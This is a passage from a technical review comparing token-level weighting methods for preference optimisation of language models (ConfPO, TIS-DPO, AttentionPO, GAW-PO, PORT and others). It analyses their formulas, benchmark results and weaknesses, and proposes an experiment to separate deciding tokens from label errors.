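A higher curve is weaker evidence that ConfPO prevents overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues noted that some changes increase KL without affecting the reward. Changes to filler phrases are an example. Leaving the filler alone lowers KL, which moves a point to the left on the plot, but it doesn't improve any answer or correct any fault in the labels. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on overoptimisation needs further study.

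### A weaker KL penalty where the starting model was unsure

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, use confidence to change the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and leave the reward alone. Their penalty is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(s)^{k}\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}\right], \qquad J(s) = \frac{H_{\max}-H(s)}{H_{\max}}$$

where s is the text so far and a is the next token. H is the entropy of the reference policy's next-token probabilities, and H_max is the largest value it can have. J is 1 if the reference policy is certain of the next token and 0 if it finds every token equally likely. The exponent k controls how quickly the penalty weakens as certainty falls.

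The team trained a small GPT-2 model, with 85 million parameters, to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model handled most of the steps for longer numbers without trouble, but it tended to fail at a few *critical tokens*. At these tokens, it had to copy out a number with one more digit than it had seen in training, and it was inclined to treat the number as shorter. A mistake there always led to a wrong final answer.

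The model's certainty was lower on the critical tokens than on the others, by 0.33 for N = 3 and 0.13 for N = 7. If certainty on the other tokens was close to 1, an exponent of 10 would cut the penalty on the N = 7 critical tokens to about a quarter.

When the team trained the N = 7 model on eight digits, the modified penalty led to significantly higher accuracy than the standard one. With the modified penalty, the probability of the right choice at two critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting level. The advantage held for a wide range of exponents.

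This is a clean demonstration, but it covers only one small task with a reward that is always right. If the reward comes from a learned model, weakening the KL penalty also makes it easier to exploit errors in that reward, and the reference policy's uncertainty about the next token is not evidence that the reward model is accurate there. Huang and colleagues argue instead for a stricter penalty on important tokens, because these tokens influence the reward most and are therefore the easiest to overoptimise.

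Vassoyan and colleagues also note that their penalty does not deal with overconfidence. If the starting model is certain of a wrong token, J is close to 1 and the full penalty applies.

### Weights from other sources

Confidence in a single token takes little compute to measure but is only loosely related to the preference. Other methods try to measure the relation more directly.

TIS-DPO (2025) sets a token's weight using the log-ratio of its probabilities under two contrasting models. In the version that Dutulescu and colleagues tested, one model is trained with DPO and the other with DPO on reversed labels, and the log-ratio is limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. A token in a chosen response gets a high weight if it is much more likely under the first model than under the second, and the rule is reversed for rejected responses. TIS-DPO averaged 41.3% on eleven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning,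 coding and question answering, only slightly above DPO's 41.0%, although it requires training two extra models.

In AttentionPO, Huang and colleagues weight tokens using attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They show the reference policy both responses, ask which is better, and measure the attention from its one-token verdict to each token in the responses. They repeat this with the order swapped, average the results, and scale the weights so that they average 1 in each response. The first token needs a correction because it attracts a large share of attention regardless of its content. The method requires two extra forward passes per pair of responses.

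| Starting model and test | DPO | SimPO | AttentionPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-Base, AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | 22.9 | 32.3 | 21.6 |
| Llama-3-Base, Arena-Hard | 38.5 | 47.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | 49.0 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 54.0 | 54.9 | 52.1 |

The win rates show a clear gain over DPO in two rows and a small loss in the other two. The highest-weighted words were mostly "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and similar. These often carry the substance of an answer, but asking for a verdict may also draw attention to words that resemble one.

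Dutulescu and colleagues instead calculate what would happen if training penalised each rejected token. They compute the gradient that would make the token more likely and compare it with the gradient that would make the chosen response more likely. If the two point the same way, penalising the token would also make the chosen response less likely, so the token gets a low weight. The score s_t is the larger of two dot products, one with the gradient for the chosen response in the same pair and one with the average gradient over all chosen responses. The weight is

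$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{i}|s_i|}\right)$$

Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1. In one example, a rejected response labelled a series of oxides as acidic or basic and got some wrong. The word "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

The fraction in this formula always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and GAW-PO penalises every rejected token less than DPO does. To test how much it matters which tokens get which weights, Dutulescu and colleagues trained one model with a weight of 0.489 (GAW-PO's average) on every rejected token, and another with random weights. At β = 0.002, GAW-PO averaged 47.8%, equal weights 45.7% and random weights 44.5%, while DPO lost almost all its performance. Most of the stability therefore comes from penalising rejected responses less. The choice of tokens adds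 about 2 points, more than half of which comes from one coding benchmark.

At the usual β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0%, one point above DPO, but it trained with five times DPO's learning rate. When both methods used the same rate, they performed similarly at high values of β. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, more than the 40 needed for a training run, although the same weights can be reused across runs.

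*PORT* starts from the possibility that the label is wrong. It proves that the weights that minimise an upper bound on the bias from wrong labels are proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|\big)$$

where η is the chance that the pair's label is reversed, λ sets the strength of the correction, and δ_t is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected tokens at position t. Since η is the same for the whole pair, the theorem gives less weight to the tokens with the largest gradients. These are largely the tokens that ConfPO keeps.

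The practical rule avoids computing gradients. It ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a training batch and sets

$$w_t = 1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_{r,t} - F_{c,t})\big)$$

where F is a token's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. A position gets a low weight if the rejected token is likely and the chosen one is unlikely. (The paper's overview diagram shows the exponent without its minus sign, which would do the reverse.) The rule is only a rough version of the theorem. Its rank difference has a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, and it gives extra weight to an unlikely rejected token, whose gradient is also large. It also compares the two responses position by position, which means little once their wording has diverged.

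With 30% of labels reversed, Llama-2-7B trained with PORT beat its starting model in 67.6% of comparisons, against 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for the best method that works on whole pairs. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 53.6%, 46.3% and 53.8%. But PORT's weights range from 1.11 to 2.02, so every token counts for more than in DPO. The experiments include no control that gives every token the same weight of about 1.5.

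*PORT* targets errors within a response, but its experiments reversed whole labels. The safety results are also limited, as they rest on 100 prompts and the classifier accepted one long, irrelevant answer about Mother's Day as harmless.

| Method | Tokens it weights | Source of the weight | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConfPO | Both responses, 0 or 1 | Policy's probability for the token | None |
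| TIS-DPO | Both responses | Gap between two contrasting models | Two models |
| AttentionPO | Both responses | Attention when judging the pair | Two forward passes per pair |
| GAW-PO | Rejected response only | Effect of the penalty on the chosen response | More than one training run |
| PORT | Both, position by position | Rank of the token's probability | Almost none |

### Decision point or accident?

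*PORT* uses a pair in which one response says the capital of Australia is Canberra and the other says Sydney. This pair shows where ConfPO and PORT conflict. Suppose one city is at the 90th percentile of a model's token probabilities and the other is at the 10th, with ConfPO's threshold between them. In the table, "right" means that the label prefers Canberra.

| City the model finds likelier | Label | Token ConfPO trains on | PORT weight |
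| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | Right | Sydney, downwards | 1.91 |
| Canberra | Reversed | Sydney, upwards | 1.18 |
| Sydney | Right | Canberra, upwards | 1.18 |
| Sydney | Reversed | Canberra, downwards | 1.91 |

In the two middle rows, the chosen token is unlikely and the rejected one is likely. The cause in the second row is a wrong label, and in the third it is a misconception in the model that the label would correct. ConfPO trains on the unlikely token in both cases, and PORT reduces the weight in both. Token probabilities alone can't distinguish a wrong label from a misconception. Corrections for whole pairs face the same ambiguity, but token-level corrections also have to deal with errors inside correctly preferred responses.

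Suppose the chosen response correctly names Canberra but dates its foundation to 1813 instead of 1913. The annotator preferred the response for the city and missed the error in the date. If the model assigns low probability to both "Canberra" and the wrong digit, ConfPO keeps both tokens in the loss and raises their probabilities. Reversing or down-weighting the preference label would not help, because the label is right. DPO already gives the wrong digit a large gradient, and ConfPO increases that digit's share of the total gradient.

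The two-model comparison in TIS-DPO might help here, since its models learn from the whole data set. If many other pairs contain the correct date, the model trained on the original labels is unlikely to give the wrong digit a higher probability than the other model does. GAW-PO would not help, because it treats everything in the chosen response as worth learning. Dutulescu and colleagues do limit the influence of unlikely chosen tokens on its weights by dividing each token's gradient by 2(1 − p) before adding the gradients, so that a few such tokens do not determine the direction for the whole response.

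### The objection to self-assessed weights

*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, based on models that describe images. Several methods give more weight to tokens whose probability depends strongly on the image, as measured by the model being trained. These weights reinforce what the model already recognises. In one example, the model readily recognises the men in a picture but barely detects the ships, so training concentrates on "men" and neglects "ships".

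Their method, UE-DPO, looks for tokens where the model seems to be guessing from language. It blurs the image and records the token that the model would then predict. It then returns to the clear image and measures uncertainty as

$$u = \text{logit of the blurred-image guess} - \text{logit of the actual token}$$

A high u means that the model still favours its guess even with the clear image. Among the chosen tokens that depend least on the image, UE-DPO gives more weight to those with a high u. Among the rejected tokens that depend most on the image, it penalises those with a high u less, so that training does not erase visual knowledge the model has barely learned.

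The original objection does not apply to ConfPO, because ConfPO favours tokens that the model predicts poorly, but a related problem does. In the third row of the Australia table, ConfPO drops "Sydney", the model's confident mistake, from the rejected response. Raising the probability of "Canberra" still makes "Sydney" less likely in that sentence, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But ConfPO does not directly penalise a confident error in a rejected response if the chosen response never addresses that error. The original objection fits PORT better, because PORT gives the most weight to positions where the model already agrees with the label.

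UE-DPO also relies on the model's own logits, and it treats every chosen token as correct. If a chosen description mentions a ship that is not in the picture, u is likely to be high for the tokens that mention the ship, and those tokens can get extra weight.

AttentionPO and GAW-PO compute the weights once before training, so the policy cannot change them as it learns. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue that fixed weights become outdated because the size of each token's implicit reward changes substantially during training. Their method updates the weights throughout training, using the strength of each token's contribution and the confidence in it. They report gains over DPO of up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Updating the weights this way keeps them current but reintroduces the circularity that Zhang and colleagues criticise.

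### How to separate the two readings

An experiment could test whether low-confidence tokens are mainly those that decide the preference or mainly accidental errors by planting both kinds in the data. A team would start with pairs in which one known token, such as the name of a capital city, decides the preference. They would include some deciding tokens to which the model assigns low probability and others to which it assigns high probability. They would then insert errors, such as wrong dates, into some of the chosen responses, matching the errors' probabilities to those of the low-probability deciding tokens. In a separate set of pairs, they would reverse the preference label.

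The team would train policies on this data with DPO, ConfPO and PORT, along with versions that use random or equal weights with the same average. They would then test on new prompts how often each policy gives the right capital and how often it repeats the planted errors. If low confidence mostly marks decisions, ConfPO should learn more of the capitals than the controls without repeating more of the errors. If it learns both faster, it is amplifying any tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Varying the share of planted errors would show when ConfPO's advantage disappears.

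Facts that the model initially gets wrong would be the hardest test for PORT. If PORT repeats fewer planted errors but also corrects fewer misconceptions, its resistance to noise comes partly from learning less. People could then mark the words that decided their preference in a small set of responses, which would show how often each case occurs in real data.
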